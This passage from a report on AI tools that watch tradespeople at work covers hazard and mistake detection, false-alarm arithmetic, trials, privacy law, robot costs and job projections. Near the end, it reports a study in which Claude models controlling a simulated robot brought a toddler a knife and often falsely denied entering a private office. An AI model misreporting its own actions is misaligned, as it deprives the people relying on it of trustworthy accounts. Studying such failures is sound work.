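Relying on the plan is risky because the tool is meant to find where the building departs from it. In Wang and García de Soto's experiment, giving the agent an existing building model raised the number of ceiling parts it found in the 360-degree photos from 12 to 66. But in the laboratory, somebody had drawn the model's lights and furniture by hand without measuring them. With this model, the agent working from phone video misplaced the lights by 59 cm on average, against 11 cm without it, because it copied the model's mistakes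 instead of using the better evidence in the video.

A buyer can run a simple test by moving a few sockets and one duct in a copy of the plan, running the tool on a finished floor with that copy, and counting how many of the changes it reports. If it reports none, it is mostly repeating the plan instead of checking the site.

The software can also identify each room from a printed code on the door frame, much like the bar codes that Kiva stuck to warehouse floors. Fault diagnosis hardly needs any of this, since the worker can say which boiler she is looking at and photograph the plate with its model number.

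### Recognising objects and hazards

Current models are good at naming the things in a picture but much worse at judging whether the scene is dangerous. *SafeBuild-Bench* (Cui, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses about 3,000 expert-checked images, drawn from more than 100,000 inspection records from over 50 building locations. In 2,200 of its 3,314 tasks, a model picks the main hazard from four similar options. In the rest, it describes the hazard or confirms that there isn't one. The best overall score was near 60 out of 100. Cui and colleagues deliberately favoured rare hazards and images that confuse models, so scores on photos from an ordinary day would probably be higher.

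False alarms are a particular problem. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 pairs of images that showed the same worker and excavator, close together in one image and safely apart in the other. The paper tested two small open vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. One classified 74% of the safe scenes as hazardous, and the other classified all of them as hazardous.

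Zhou then looked inside the models to find out why. Both had recognised the worker and the machine, and their internal signals distinguished near from far fairly well. But their answers depended mostly on whether a worker was in the picture, which moved the hazard score 2.4 times as much as distance did in one model and 3.2 times as much in the other. When Zhou based one model's decision on its internal estimate of the distance, the share of safe scenes that it left alone rose from 36% to 58%, and it still caught the same share of hazards. That is a real improvement, but the model still flagged 42% of safe scenes, which is too many for a usable alarm. Larger models may do better, but buyers can run a similar test by photographing the same people and machines in safe positions and checking whether the tool raises an alarm.

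A camera may be the wrong sensor for this hazard. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* describes a system by Baek and Choi for mines and building sites, in which Bluetooth beacons detect that a machine is near and the glasses only display the warning.

### Recognising steps and mistakes in video

Until recently, AI could not spot a worker's mistakes on video. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey with its own tests, concluded that the models of the time could not be applied directly to the job. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EgoErrorVQA*, reached a similar result with 1,857 multiple-choice questions about first-person clips of cooking, tent assembly, toy assembly and handicrafts (including electrical circuits). Each model received the written procedure and the name of the step, and had to identify whether the step went wrong and how.

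Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that are right, recall is the share of real errors that it catches, and the F1 score combines them into one number that is high only when both are. The best model, GPT-4o, had a precision of 17.5% and an F1 score of 20.8%, while people had a precision of 82.6% and an F1 score of 73.1%. About 29% of the clips contained an error, so flagging every clip would seem to give a precision of 29%. GPT-4o probably scored lower because an answer counted only if it also named the right kind of error.

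GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest commercial models in the comparison, are several generations old. Careful human viewers missed about a third of the errors (65.5% recall), so a tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

Training a model on examples of mistakes greatly improves its ability to detect them. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026) used 389 first-person videos of people making coffee, tea, oatmeal, pinwheels and quesadillas. The model processes each video as it plays, in windows that grow by five seconds until it predicts that a step has ended. It then reports which instruction the person was attempting, when the attempt began and ended, and whether it was correct. This training raised the F1 score of the openly available model Qwen3.8-27B from 8.9% to 84.1%.

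The score averages one F1 for mistakes and one for normal steps, so a model that divided the video properly and called every step correct would get about 47%. The untrained model must therefore have failed at the more basic task of finding where each step begins and ends. The trained model, despite its 84.1%, was weak at detecting slips, which are steps that fail to achieve their purpose, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl. It caught 11 of the 19 slips in the test videos and wrongly reported nine others, for an F1 of 56.4%. In plumbing, the counterpart of a slip is a fitting that looks tight but isn't, which is the mistake a contractor would buy the tool to catch.

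Feldman and colleagues also built a version from three separate programs that identify the step, find its boundaries and judge it. This did much worse on slips, at 37.5%, partly because a wrong guess by the first program caused errors in the other two. A buyer can learn little about the whole system from a vendor's claim of 95% accuracy in recognising steps, so the specification should require the vendor to report the share of real mistakes that lead to a correct alert.

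The tests used recorded videos of the same five recipes as the training data, so they didn't measure how well the tool handles unfamiliar tasks or how people react to an alert. The transfer problem that limits robots probably applies here too. A plumbing firm that wanted comparable results might need hundreds of recordings of its own work, including many with mistakes. Feldman and colleagues set aside 148 videos containing errors for training and tuning.

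### Comparing the work with a reference

To identify mistakes, the software needs a description of what should have been done. For site tracking, this is usually a set of drawings, which the best models now read well. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 2,183 questions about real bridge and tunnel drawings, such as which object a printed dimension belongs to. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answered between 93% and 95% correctly, while open models answered at most 64% correctly.

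The same model was much weaker at changing a drawing. When Zheng and colleagues altered one dimension and asked for a revised sheet, it wrote only 48% of the affected values correctly. It usually found the values that had to change but miscalculated them, and one wrong bar length made every total that depended on it wrong. So a tool can reasonably answer "what does the drawing show here?", but a person should redo the arithmetic when the site doesn't match the drawing and the design has to change.

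Zheng and colleagues used clean prints, but prints on site are often creased and marked in pencil. They also did not score compliance with building codes. To check compliance, the tool needs the edition of the code in force locally, and it should show the clause it relied on so that the electrician can read it before arguing with an inspector.

*From Seeing to Acting* points out that a tool guiding workers through a written procedure must find the current local version, keep its place when something interrupts the worker, and distinguish acceptable variation from real deviation. An experienced electrician may wire a room in an unusual order without doing anything wrong. Feldman and colleagues use a separate label for steps that a person does differently from the instructions, since these don't always affect the result. A buyer could ask for a tool that records such steps without raising an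 alert.

The software can't be sure that a worker has skipped a pressure test while the worker could still do it. Feldman and colleagues' system decides whether a step was skipped only when the video ends, which on site may be after the wall is closed. The specification should therefore set a deadline for each important step, for example by requiring the tool to have a record of the pressure test before anyone covers the pipe.

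Repair work often has no list of steps. The closest equivalent is the troubleshooting flowchart in a manufacturer's manual, where the layout conveys as much as the words. In *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and Emmanouilidis (2026) used two models to convert these charts into a form that software can follow. One model handled layout better and the other wording, depending on the prompt, so someone who knows the equipment should check every converted chart before technicians use it.

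Wasted time is the hardest thing to judge from pictures. A camera can time how long a plumber stands still, but the plumber may be thinking, waiting for another trade or listening for a leak. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?* (2026) tested general models on workers' actions and emotions in 1,000 site images and found that performance varied widely between tasks and categories. It seems safer to measure delays between tasks, such as four days between one crew finishing a room and the next crew starting, than to judge how individual workers use their time.

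### How many alerts are right

Because mistakes are rare, even a good detector annoys crews with false alerts. Suppose a crew carries out 500 steps a day and gets 10 of them (2%) wrong. A tool that catches 90% of errors raises 9 correct alerts. If it also flags 5% of the 490 good steps, it raises 24.5 false ones, so only about 27% of its alerts are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of steps that are wrong, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of good steps flagged, then

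share of alerts that are right = *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Steps wrong | Errors caught | Good steps flagged | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 24.5 | 27% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 9 | 4.9 | 65% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1% | 2.25 | 5.0 | 31% |

The last row describes the same tool as the second row, used with a more careful crew. Almost any product will therefore look good in a demonstration video where every fourth step is wrong. The figures to ask a vendor for are the share of good steps the tool flags and the number of ordinary working hours over which the vendor measured it.

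Feldman and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of how well a real system performs. The test videos contained 73 deviations. Their best version reported 82, of which 55 matched a real one in type and position. If the other 27 all fell on correct steps, it wrongly flagged about 4% of those steps. In the 33 videos with no mistakes, it flagged 8 of 414 steps, or about 2%. With these rates and 2% of steps wrong, the formula implies that between about 26% and 44% of alerts would be right. The counts come from a tea-making test in which the model had seen the recipe before.

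Zhou's corrected excavator model still flagged 42% of safe scenes. At that rate, it would raise about 206 false alarms in 490 safe scenes, so users would probably switch it off.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on how serious the mistake is. A few minutes of checking is worthwhile if the alert might prevent a flooded kitchen, but not if it concerns a missing cable clip. It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of mistake, interrupt the worker only for the serious ones, and list the others at the end of the job.

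### Advising the worker and keeping a record

More sophisticated displays don't always help workers more. *Do augmented reality headsets help construction workers or add more work* (2026), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes an experiment by Jia, Bulbul and Gabbard in which six people who knew how to use a nail gun each built three full-size timber wall frames in a laboratory, one from paper, one using plain diagrams in a headset and one using graphics that the headset aligned with the timber. The plain diagrams gave the best balance between performance and awareness of the surroundings. The aligned graphics reduced some errors on small-scale work, but they raised mental workload and blocked part of the view, which matters when using a nail gun. With only six participants, the study is weak evidence for plain diagrams, which are also cheaper and don't require precise tracking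 of the camera's position.

For fault diagnosis, the tool should give a short list of possible causes with a test for each, and prompt the worker for the result before it continues. A single confident answer may lead the worker to replace a part that works.

The tool's record of the work may be as useful as its advice. A dated photo of the pipes behind a kitchen wall would spare a plumber much of the searching for a leak ten years later, if the firm still has the photo and the householder can get it. On large sites, records also help settle disputes. A contractor who used the site-tracking system Buildots on five projects told AIwire (2021) that it gave him evidence nobody could argue with, although at the time the data took 36 hours to arrive.

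### What field trials have found

There is little good evidence from real work, and most of it concerns on-screen instructions without any AI. *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025) reports one of the better experiments, run at a training centre in Zaragoza. The analysis covered 23 apprentices who repaired chipped car windshields by following step-by-step instructions, 11 on a headset and 12 on a phone. An expert timed the work and graded it with a checklist. All the apprentices repeated the task four weeks later.

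The first time, the headset group took 49.4 minutes on average and the phone group 47.9, which is no real difference, but the headset group did better work. A month later, though the apprentices had not practised with the devices in between, the headset group took 34.9 minutes and the phone group 40.1, and the gap in quality had closed. A one-day trial would have missed both changes. Both groups received the same instructions, so the experiment measures the value of the headset rather than the advice.

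Gürerk and colleagues review earlier trials, which had mixed results. In one from 1999, 15 people assembled a computer motherboard almost 50% faster with a headset than with paper instructions. In another, eight operators set up a machine about as quickly and accurately with a headset as with a tablet, but they preferred the tablet.

Vendors report larger and more commercial results, with less detail on how they got them.

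- Vixxo's *AI in the Field* (2026) claims that technicians finish repairs 10–15% faster with the company's voice assistant.
- Buildots' *Accelerate time-to-market in data center construction* claims that its tracking avoided four weeks of delay and saved 4.3% in rework costs at each of Intel's chip plants in one building programme.

Neither page describes a comparison group, so the claim that a plant would have been late without the software is an estimate by someone at the vendor or the customer.

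Anecdotes about photo diagnosis are also common. One firm told KTVZ, an Oregon television station, that its technicians photograph a broken water heater and get a list of recommendations from ChatGPT, and that some older technicians are "kind of amazed" by the answers. This is decent evidence of uptake, but it doesn't show how often the recommendations were right or whether the technicians would have thought of them anyway.

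No published randomised trial appears to have measured how AI that watches tradespeople at work affects rework or injuries on real sites. If a vendor claims fewer accidents, buyers should ask for the hours worked and the accident rate in comparable crews without the tool.

### Running a sound trial

A large contractor could fill much of this gap itself by giving the tool to some crews, chosen at random. It should randomise whole crews because workers in one crew help each other, share devices and answer to the same foreman, so if only half a crew had the tool, the other half wouldn't really be working without it. The choice should be random because crews that volunteer are usually keener than the rest.

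Before the trial starts, the tool can run silently in all the crews for a few weeks, recording the alerts it would have raised. Inspectors then check a sample of those alerts and a sample of the steps the tool didn't flag, which gives the firm its own values for the three quantities in the false-alarm formula. If the tool does badly, the firm can send it back to the vendor before it has interrupted anybody.

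*From Seeing to Acting* recommends judging such tools by completion time, rework, first-pass quality and workload as well as recognition accuracy. The firm should choose the main measure before the trial. The inspectors who grade the work shouldn't know which crews have the tool, and the comparison crews should have good instructions on paper or a phone. Otherwise, the trial may only show that instructions help. The reversal that Gürerk and colleagues found after four weeks suggests that the trial should run for several months.

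Such trials need more crews than people expect. Suppose the firm hopes to cut return visits from 10% of jobs to 7%. A standard formula gives about 1,350 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that cut at the usual 5% significance level. But jobs by the same crew resemble each other, so that number must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of jobs per crew and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between crews. With 60 jobs per crew and an assumed ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.18, so the trial needs about 2,950 jobs, or 50 crews, in each group.

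Time is easier to study. Under the same assumptions, if job times vary by about 40% around their average, ten crews in each group would be enough to detect a 10% saving. Serious injuries are so rare that only a consortium of firms or an insurer could run a large enough trial. Near misses are more common, but a crew with a camera will probably report more of them simply because more of them are seen.

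### Consent, monitoring and liability

Cameras that record site work also record the workers. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets a firm rely on consent only if people can freely refuse, and regulators doubt that employees usually can. Employers therefore normally need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion. They must tell workers what they record and why, collect no more than they need, and assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is systematic. National rules also apply. In Germany, for example, works councils, which represent employees, have a say over technology that can monitor them.

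Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which rules out some of what researchers have tested on site images. The Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, and employers must inform workers before using such a system. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so a buyer should check which date now applies.

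The United States has no general federal law on filming people at work. Federal labour law forbids employers to spy on union organising, and wiretap laws restrict the recording of conversations. Some states, including California, generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to recording, which affects any camera with a microphone in a customer's kitchen. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting face geometry or fingerprints. A plumber's camera glasses also film customers and their families, who have their own privacy interests.

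The simplest way to protect workers' privacy is to design the tool so that it doesn't need to identify anyone. Site tracking can still count sockets with faces blurred. Guidance video can stay on the device and be deleted automatically at the end of the job unless the worker chooses to keep a clip. A written rule against using the alerts for discipline also improves the data, because workers who expect punishment are likely to cover the camera.

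If the tool's advice is wrong, the customer's claim will usually be against the contractor, who agreed to do the work and often holds the licence. The contractor may then try to recover the money from the vendor, but the vendor's contract probably limits its liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them or damages their private property, but it doesn't cover a contractor's cost of redoing the job. In the United States, liability depends on state law, and courts haven't settled when software counts as a product.

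Any dispute over who pays will be about what happened, so the tool should record the picture, its advice, the software version and the worker's response for each serious alert. The firm should also tell its insurer that its electricians use the tool, preferably before the first claim.

### Footage that trains robots

Developers can also use video of people doing a task to train robots. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where men gave workers GoPro cameras and smart glasses. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there for $90 a month, was wearing one of the devices for the third time. She learned from NPR's reporter that the recordings were meant to train robots to do her job, and said, "Nobody told me anything about it."

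A guidance tool for electricians would collect much the same material, with better labels, because the software has already marked each step and mistake. A contract that lets the vendor use recordings "to improve its services" could cover robot training even if robots are never mentioned. Although one van's video is worth little for this purpose, the combined video from ten thousand vans might be worth more than the subscriptions.

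Both the contractor and the workers therefore have reason to agree on how the footage may be used before anyone puts on a camera. The contract can forbid any use beyond the tool itself, or it can let workers choose separately whether to allow robot training. Under the second option, workers who refuse can still use the tool, and those who agree receive a stated payment and can withdraw recordings that the vendor hasn't yet used. Once a model has been trained on a video, the company can delete the video but can't easily remove what the model learned from it.

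## Working out whether automating a task pays

Under the usual break-even rule, automating a task pays when the system costs less over its life than the labour it replaces. The system's cost includes building or buying, installing, running, maintaining and supervising it. The labour cost is what the workers cost their employer, multiplied by the share of their time that the task takes.

A single task often takes up only a small share of a worker's time. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fit to use. A camera system that took over the checking would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year in wages.

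Automating this task would cost far more than it saves, based on figures elsewhere in Svanberg and colleagues' paper. They put an employer's full cost at 1.45 times the wage, which raises the saving to about $20,900 a year. They also assume that a system lasts five years and discount future money at 5% a year, so five years of savings are worth about $95,000 today. Building a production-ready system costs $1,765,000 and maintaining it costs $242,840 a year. Over five years, at the same discount rate, that comes to about $2.9 million, not counting data or computing. The system would break even only in a bakery with about 150 bakers, a size that Svanberg and colleagues call the minimum viable scale.

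### Computer vision in 2024

Svanberg and colleagues applied the rule to 414 visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading medical scans. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of training a system to that standard. Greater accuracy is expensive because, in their formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many training examples.

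"Beyond AI Exposure" found that firms would save money by automating 23% of the labour, measured by pay, that goes into visual tasks. These tasks account for only 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, so the part worth automating was about 0.4% of all pay in those businesses.

The main obstacle was scale. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted this would happen soon, because vendors would have to sell to thousands of separate firms, and a system trained in one workplace may not work in the next.

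The result was not very sensitive to the assumptions. Changing the costs one at a time, including an 80% cut in engineering costs, never raised the share above 33%, and doubling the value of the system's work raised it only to 30%. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it reached 49%. Even then, the bakery would need about 38 bakers for the system to pay for itself.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The engineering cost came from one case study of a project that forecast time series and did not involve images. More importantly, general models can now interpret photographs without special training, so a baker who is unsure about a sack of flour can send a photo of it to a chat model for almost nothing.

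The remaining cost is fitting a general model to a particular workplace. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, separates this from the cost of training the model. One manufacturer that Svanberg and colleagues studied wanted to identify its parts from customers' photos of broken ones, and a general model would still need that firm's catalogue to do this.

Automating paperwork pays even for a one-person trade firm because thousands of firms share the cost of developing the software. A self-employed electrician who could spend three fewer hours a week on quotes and records would save $6,480 over 48 weeks if her time is worth $45 an hour. Software at $100 a month would cost her $1,200 a year.

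A firm can also automate only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses more than 420 visual tasks from O\*NET to study when this is the better choice. It measures a task's complexity by counting the separate judgements involved and the possible answers to each. Classifying animals might take one judgement with 500 possible species, while another task might take 20 judgements, each with the answer "working" or "not working". An electrician's inspection is more like the 20 checks. Because the last few points of accuracy cost the most, it's probably cheaper to let software handle the obvious cases and leave the doubtful ones to the electrician. But she still has to be there, which matters a great deal when the machine is a robot.

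### What a robot costs per hour

Software costs little to copy, but somebody has to build, install and maintain every robot, as 中村 points out. In its September 2026 study, Anthropic estimated the yearly cost of having robots do the same amount of work as a person, counting purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Robots can do 34% of all work, measured by hours, in at least some setting, but on this estimate they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

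Packing is one of the few jobs where robots compete with workers on cost, because they can do nearly all of it. They don't compete in welding, where 최 reports that also automating the work around the weld, such as moving large parts, would cost about five times as much as the worker.

Like the study's other figures, the 0.3% is an estimate and could be off by a lot. Published figures for the cost of a robot's work vary even more. Chaddha and Minevich (2026) give one range in their title, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, compares the $2 figure, a widely cited industry projection, with a public filing that implies about $40 an hour over five years and about $51 if the robot works a single shift. Rojas attributes the gap to differences in what each figure counts.

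Much of the spread comes from differences in hours of use. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year. Ignoring electricity, interest, installation and supervision, it costs its owner $30,000 a year however much it is used.

| Hours of work a year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 8,760 (every hour of the year) | $3.42 |
| 4,000 (two shifts) | $7.50 |
| 2,000 (one shift) | $15 |
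| 1,000 | $30 |
| 300 | $100 |

This robot would cost more than $2 an hour even if it ran nonstop. A cheaper one could get down to $2, but only if it ran most of the day and night, which is plausible in a warehouse and very unlikely in plumbing. For a contractor with 300 hours of overhead drilling a year, the robot would cost $100 an hour, however well it drilled.

Epoch AI found that most robots are also slower than people. If the hypothetical robot takes three times as long as a worker, replacing an hour of the worker's labour costs three times the figure in the table.

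### When somebody has to be there anyway

Most robots on building sites work alongside a crew that moves them, sets them up and finishes what they leave. That time belongs in the calculation too. The robot pays when

*H* × *w* × (1 − *s*) > *F*

where *H* is the number of hours of a worker's labour that the robot does in a year, *w* is what an hour of her labour costs the employer, *s* is the time people spend moving, setting up, watching and checking the robot for each hour of labour it does, and *F* is the robot's fixed cost per year. With the invented robot, *F* is $30,000. A worker paid about $31 an hour costs her employer about $45, using the multiplier of 1.45.

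| People's time per hour of labour the robot does (*s*) | Hours of labour a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 667 |
| 15 minutes | 889 |
| 30 minutes | 1,333 |
| 48 minutes | 3,333 |
| 60 minutes or more | Never pays |

The fourth row amounts to nearly two people's work for a full year. The case in the last row is common. If a plumber has to stand next to a robot that takes three hours to do what she could do in one, *s* is 3, and the robot would lose money even if it were free, because she spends three hours to save one.

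*s* falls if the supervisor can do other work nearby or watch several robots at once. If one person supervises five robots that each work at human speed, *s* is 0.2. This is easier to arrange in a factory than in five different houses, unless she can supervise remotely.

Of the two invented plumbers from the exposure scoring, the repair plumber spent 20% of her time cutting and joining new pipe, and the pipe fitter in the prefabrication shop spent 60%. In a year of 1,800 hours, that is 360 hours for the repair plumber, worth $16,200, and 1,080 hours for the fitter, worth $48,600. The robot could therefore never pay for itself with the repair plumber, even if it could work unaided in any house. In the shop, it would pay for itself with one fitter as long as *s* stayed below about 0.38, and by a wider margin if several fitters shared it.

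A small firm could hire the robot instead of buying it. A hire company that kept the robot busy for 1,000 hours a year could charge something over $30 an hour, plus delivery. If delivery and collection cost $200, they would add $5 an hour to a 40-hour job but $100 an hour to a two-hour job. Hiring therefore helps with long jobs, such as work on a block of flats, but does very little for short ones, such as fixing a leaking joint.

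Factors other than labour costs also matter. If a contractor can't find a plumber, the alternative to a robot may be a delayed building, and a robot that drills overhead may spare someone a shoulder injury. These benefits can be large enough to decide a particular case. Other factors can favour the worker, who can do something else when there is no more drilling to do.

### Whether it will take 40 years

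Anthropic also projected that if robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, robots will take about 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks. By then, prices would be about 30% of today's. A 20% fall in prices, which would take about seven years at that rate, would raise the competitive share to only 0.8% of working hours.

The projection depends heavily on the rate of decline. This table changes only that rate and keeps Anthropic's link between prices and the competitive share. The last column shows how long it would take to close the fivefold gap in welding.

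| Yearly fall in robot costs | Years until robots compete for 10% of tasks | Years until a fivefold gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |

The projection also holds wages fixed. If wages rose 1% a year while robot prices fell 3% a year, robots would reach the same price relative to workers in about 30 years. Anthropic also ran scenarios with faster progress. It lists capabilities, people's preferences and regulation as further barriers that lower prices wouldn't remove.

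There are three good reasons to think that 3% is too slow, and none of them is conclusive.

**Cheaper machines.** Some robots have quickly become much cheaper. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025, and hobbyists can build a small robot arm from a few hundred dollars of parts. Extrapolating a past 3% trend would miss a change like this.

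However, the basic versions of both humanoids come without working fingers, and the hobby arms can lift only light objects, so none of these machines could fit a pipe. The purchase price is also only part of the total cost. Suppose that the invented robot's price falls by 80%, to $20,000, while upkeep stays at $10,000 a year. At 1,000 hours of use a year, the robot's own cost drops from $30 an hour to $14. If it needs half an hour of a worker's time for every hour of labour, the total drops by 30%, from $52.50 to $36.50, which takes it from above the worker's $45 to below it. At 300 hours of use, the total would be about $69, and the robot would still cost more than the worker. Cheap hardware probably matters most to firms that already have plenty of repetitive work.

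**Cheaper setup.** Traditionally, an engineer has had to program a robot for each new job, and for work that moves from site to site this cost can exceed all the others. If an engineer who charges $100 an hour needs 16 hours to set up a robot for a ten-hour task, setup adds $160 to every hour of work. If a general-purpose model reduces setup to one hour of the time of a worker paid $45 an hour, it adds $4.50, which saves more than any plausible fall in the price of the hardware would.

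The reduction is plausible. In Anthropic's Project Fetch, a model took under ten minutes on robot-programming tasks that had taken a team of people several hours. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which OpenAI's Astra, a general model, beat the best specialised robot-control models at handling objects.

Somebody may still have to watch the robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models behaved well when they only read about the situations, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, though it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so these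 are not real-world rates. Still, a contractor who can't rely on the robot's report of whether it tested a joint will have to send someone to check, so *s* will stay high however fast the setup becomes.

**Jumps in capability.** Steady price trends can mislead when a machine learns to do more kinds of work. If the robot that drills for 300 hours a year could also carry materials, cut pipe and fix brackets, it might be in use for 1,500 hours, and its cost would fall from $100 an hour to $20. Price cuts of 3% a year would take 53 years to lower the cost that much.

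The think tank RethinkX makes a broader version of this argument in *Why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs*. It proposes measuring robots by tasks per hour per dollar, and expects their range of tasks, hours of work and upfront cost all to improve rapidly. Because such gains multiply, if a robot got 10% cheaper, worked 10% faster and ran for 10% more hours every year, its cost per task would fall by about 26% a year, and the fivefold gap in welding would close in between five and six years.

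This is probably the strongest objection to the 40-year figure, but it also has the worst record of failed predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive, including one from a Wall Street analyst who told *TIME* in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean home by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think the evidence for general-purpose robots is now much better than it was, and they are probably right, but Anthropic's count of what robots can do has so far grown only gradually.

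The multiplication is also limited by the amount of work near the robot. A more versatile robot would have plenty to do in a prefabrication shop or on a large new building, and 40 years looks too long for much of that work. But a repair plumber's robot would spend most of its day in the van, and the plumber would have to drive it to the house.

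## Estimating what happens to jobs and pay in the trades

Even if no robot can profitably replace repair plumbers, there may be fewer of them in ten years, or they may earn less. Employment depends on how much plumbing work customers want and can afford, and pay depends partly on how many other people can do the work.

Exposure is therefore a poor guide to job growth. Cement masons are among the workers least exposed to software, yet O\*NET's *Browse by Industry* lists their projected growth for 2025 to 2035 as slower than average. Computer and mathematical jobs are among the most exposed, and BLS expects them to grow twice as fast as the average job. Similarly, Massenkoff and McCrory note that a prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad, but that most of those jobs had grown healthily a decade later.

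### The official projections to 2035

BLS published its current ten-year projections in August 2026.

| Group | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Electricians | +9% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | +7.3% |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | +7% |
| Construction labourers and helpers | +6% |
| All jobs | +3.5% |
| Factory production jobs | −0.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

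BLS expects electricians to do well in a job market growing more slowly than in the previous decade, when total employment grew by 10.9%. It projects that their number will rise from 821,000 to 896,900, with about 72,700 openings a year. Only about 7,600 of those openings would come from growth, and the rest would come from electricians retiring or changing occupation.

Recruiters like to quote job openings. *Skilled trades leaders admit 'nothing is future-proof'* (Fore, 2026) reports an expected 1.7 million openings a year until 2034 across the skilled trades, which employ about 18 million people. That is about 9% of that workforce a year, the same rate as for electricians. But an occupation that wasn't growing at all could have nearly as high a rate.

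AI is one reason for the electricians' forecast, because BLS expects data centres to raise demand for electricity. That means more work on power stations and the grid as well as on the data centres. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects job growth of 36.5% for solar panel installers and 29.5% for wind turbine technicians, although the two occupations together add fewer than 15,000 jobs. Demand for plumbers depends less on this boom. In the previous edition of its plumbers' profile, BLS attributed their growth to new construction, the upkeep of existing buildings and fire codes that require sprinklers.

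Much data-centre work ends when construction is finished. Electrical Contractor's *Data Center Surge Beckons Electrical Workers* predicts repeat business from upgrades and maintenance, which is plausible, but an electrician who finishes an apprenticeship in 2031 can't be sure that companies will still be building data centres at today's pace.

BLS also generally adjusts its projections for new technology only when it has convincing evidence of a long-term change. Its projected 9% growth in electrician jobs therefore mostly leaves out a breakthrough in robotics, so citing it as evidence that robots won't do electrical work would be circular.

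### How such projections have done before

BLS's own *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 shows that the agency correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time, up from 77% in the evaluation for 2012 to 2022. Direction is fairly easy to predict when most occupations grow. BLS was less accurate about the amount of growth, projecting an average of 6.5% when actual growth was 12.9%.

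A better test is to compare the forecasts with a simple rule that every occupation keeps its current share of all jobs. The BLS forecasts did modestly better, coming closer for 475 detailed occupations while the rule came closer for 345. Massenkoff and McCrory similarly conclude that the official forecasts have added little predictive value beyond simply extending past trends.

BLS projected 6.93 million construction jobs for 2024, but the actual number was 8.21 million, according to its *Industry Projections Evaluation*. It also underestimated employment across the whole economy, and its projection of the share of all jobs held by construction and extraction workers was off by only 0.03 percentage points.

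Forecasts for plumbers have missed in the other direction, predicting too much growth. *Plumbing Workforce To Grow 18 Percent* (Plumbing & Mechanical, 2005) reported a BLS projection of 584,068 plumbers by 2012. Then the housing market crashed, and the US lost about two million construction jobs between 2006 and 2011. BLS counted 504,500 plumbers in 2024, still well short of its projection for 2012. *Job Outlook for Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* records a later BLS projection of 16% growth between 2016 and 2026, from a base of 480,600. By 2024, the number had risen by 5%.

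The forecasts also jump between editions. Projected growth in plumbing jobs rose from 4% for 2024–34 to 7% for 2025–35. ENR (2024), a construction trade magazine, reported that projected growth in construction jobs rose from 0.1% to 0.5% a year from one edition of the forecasts to the next.

New technology seems to cause the largest errors in BLS projections. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) finds that BLS usually gets the direction right but has understated the total shift between occupations by a factor of two or three. For instance, BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, but their number rose by 553%.

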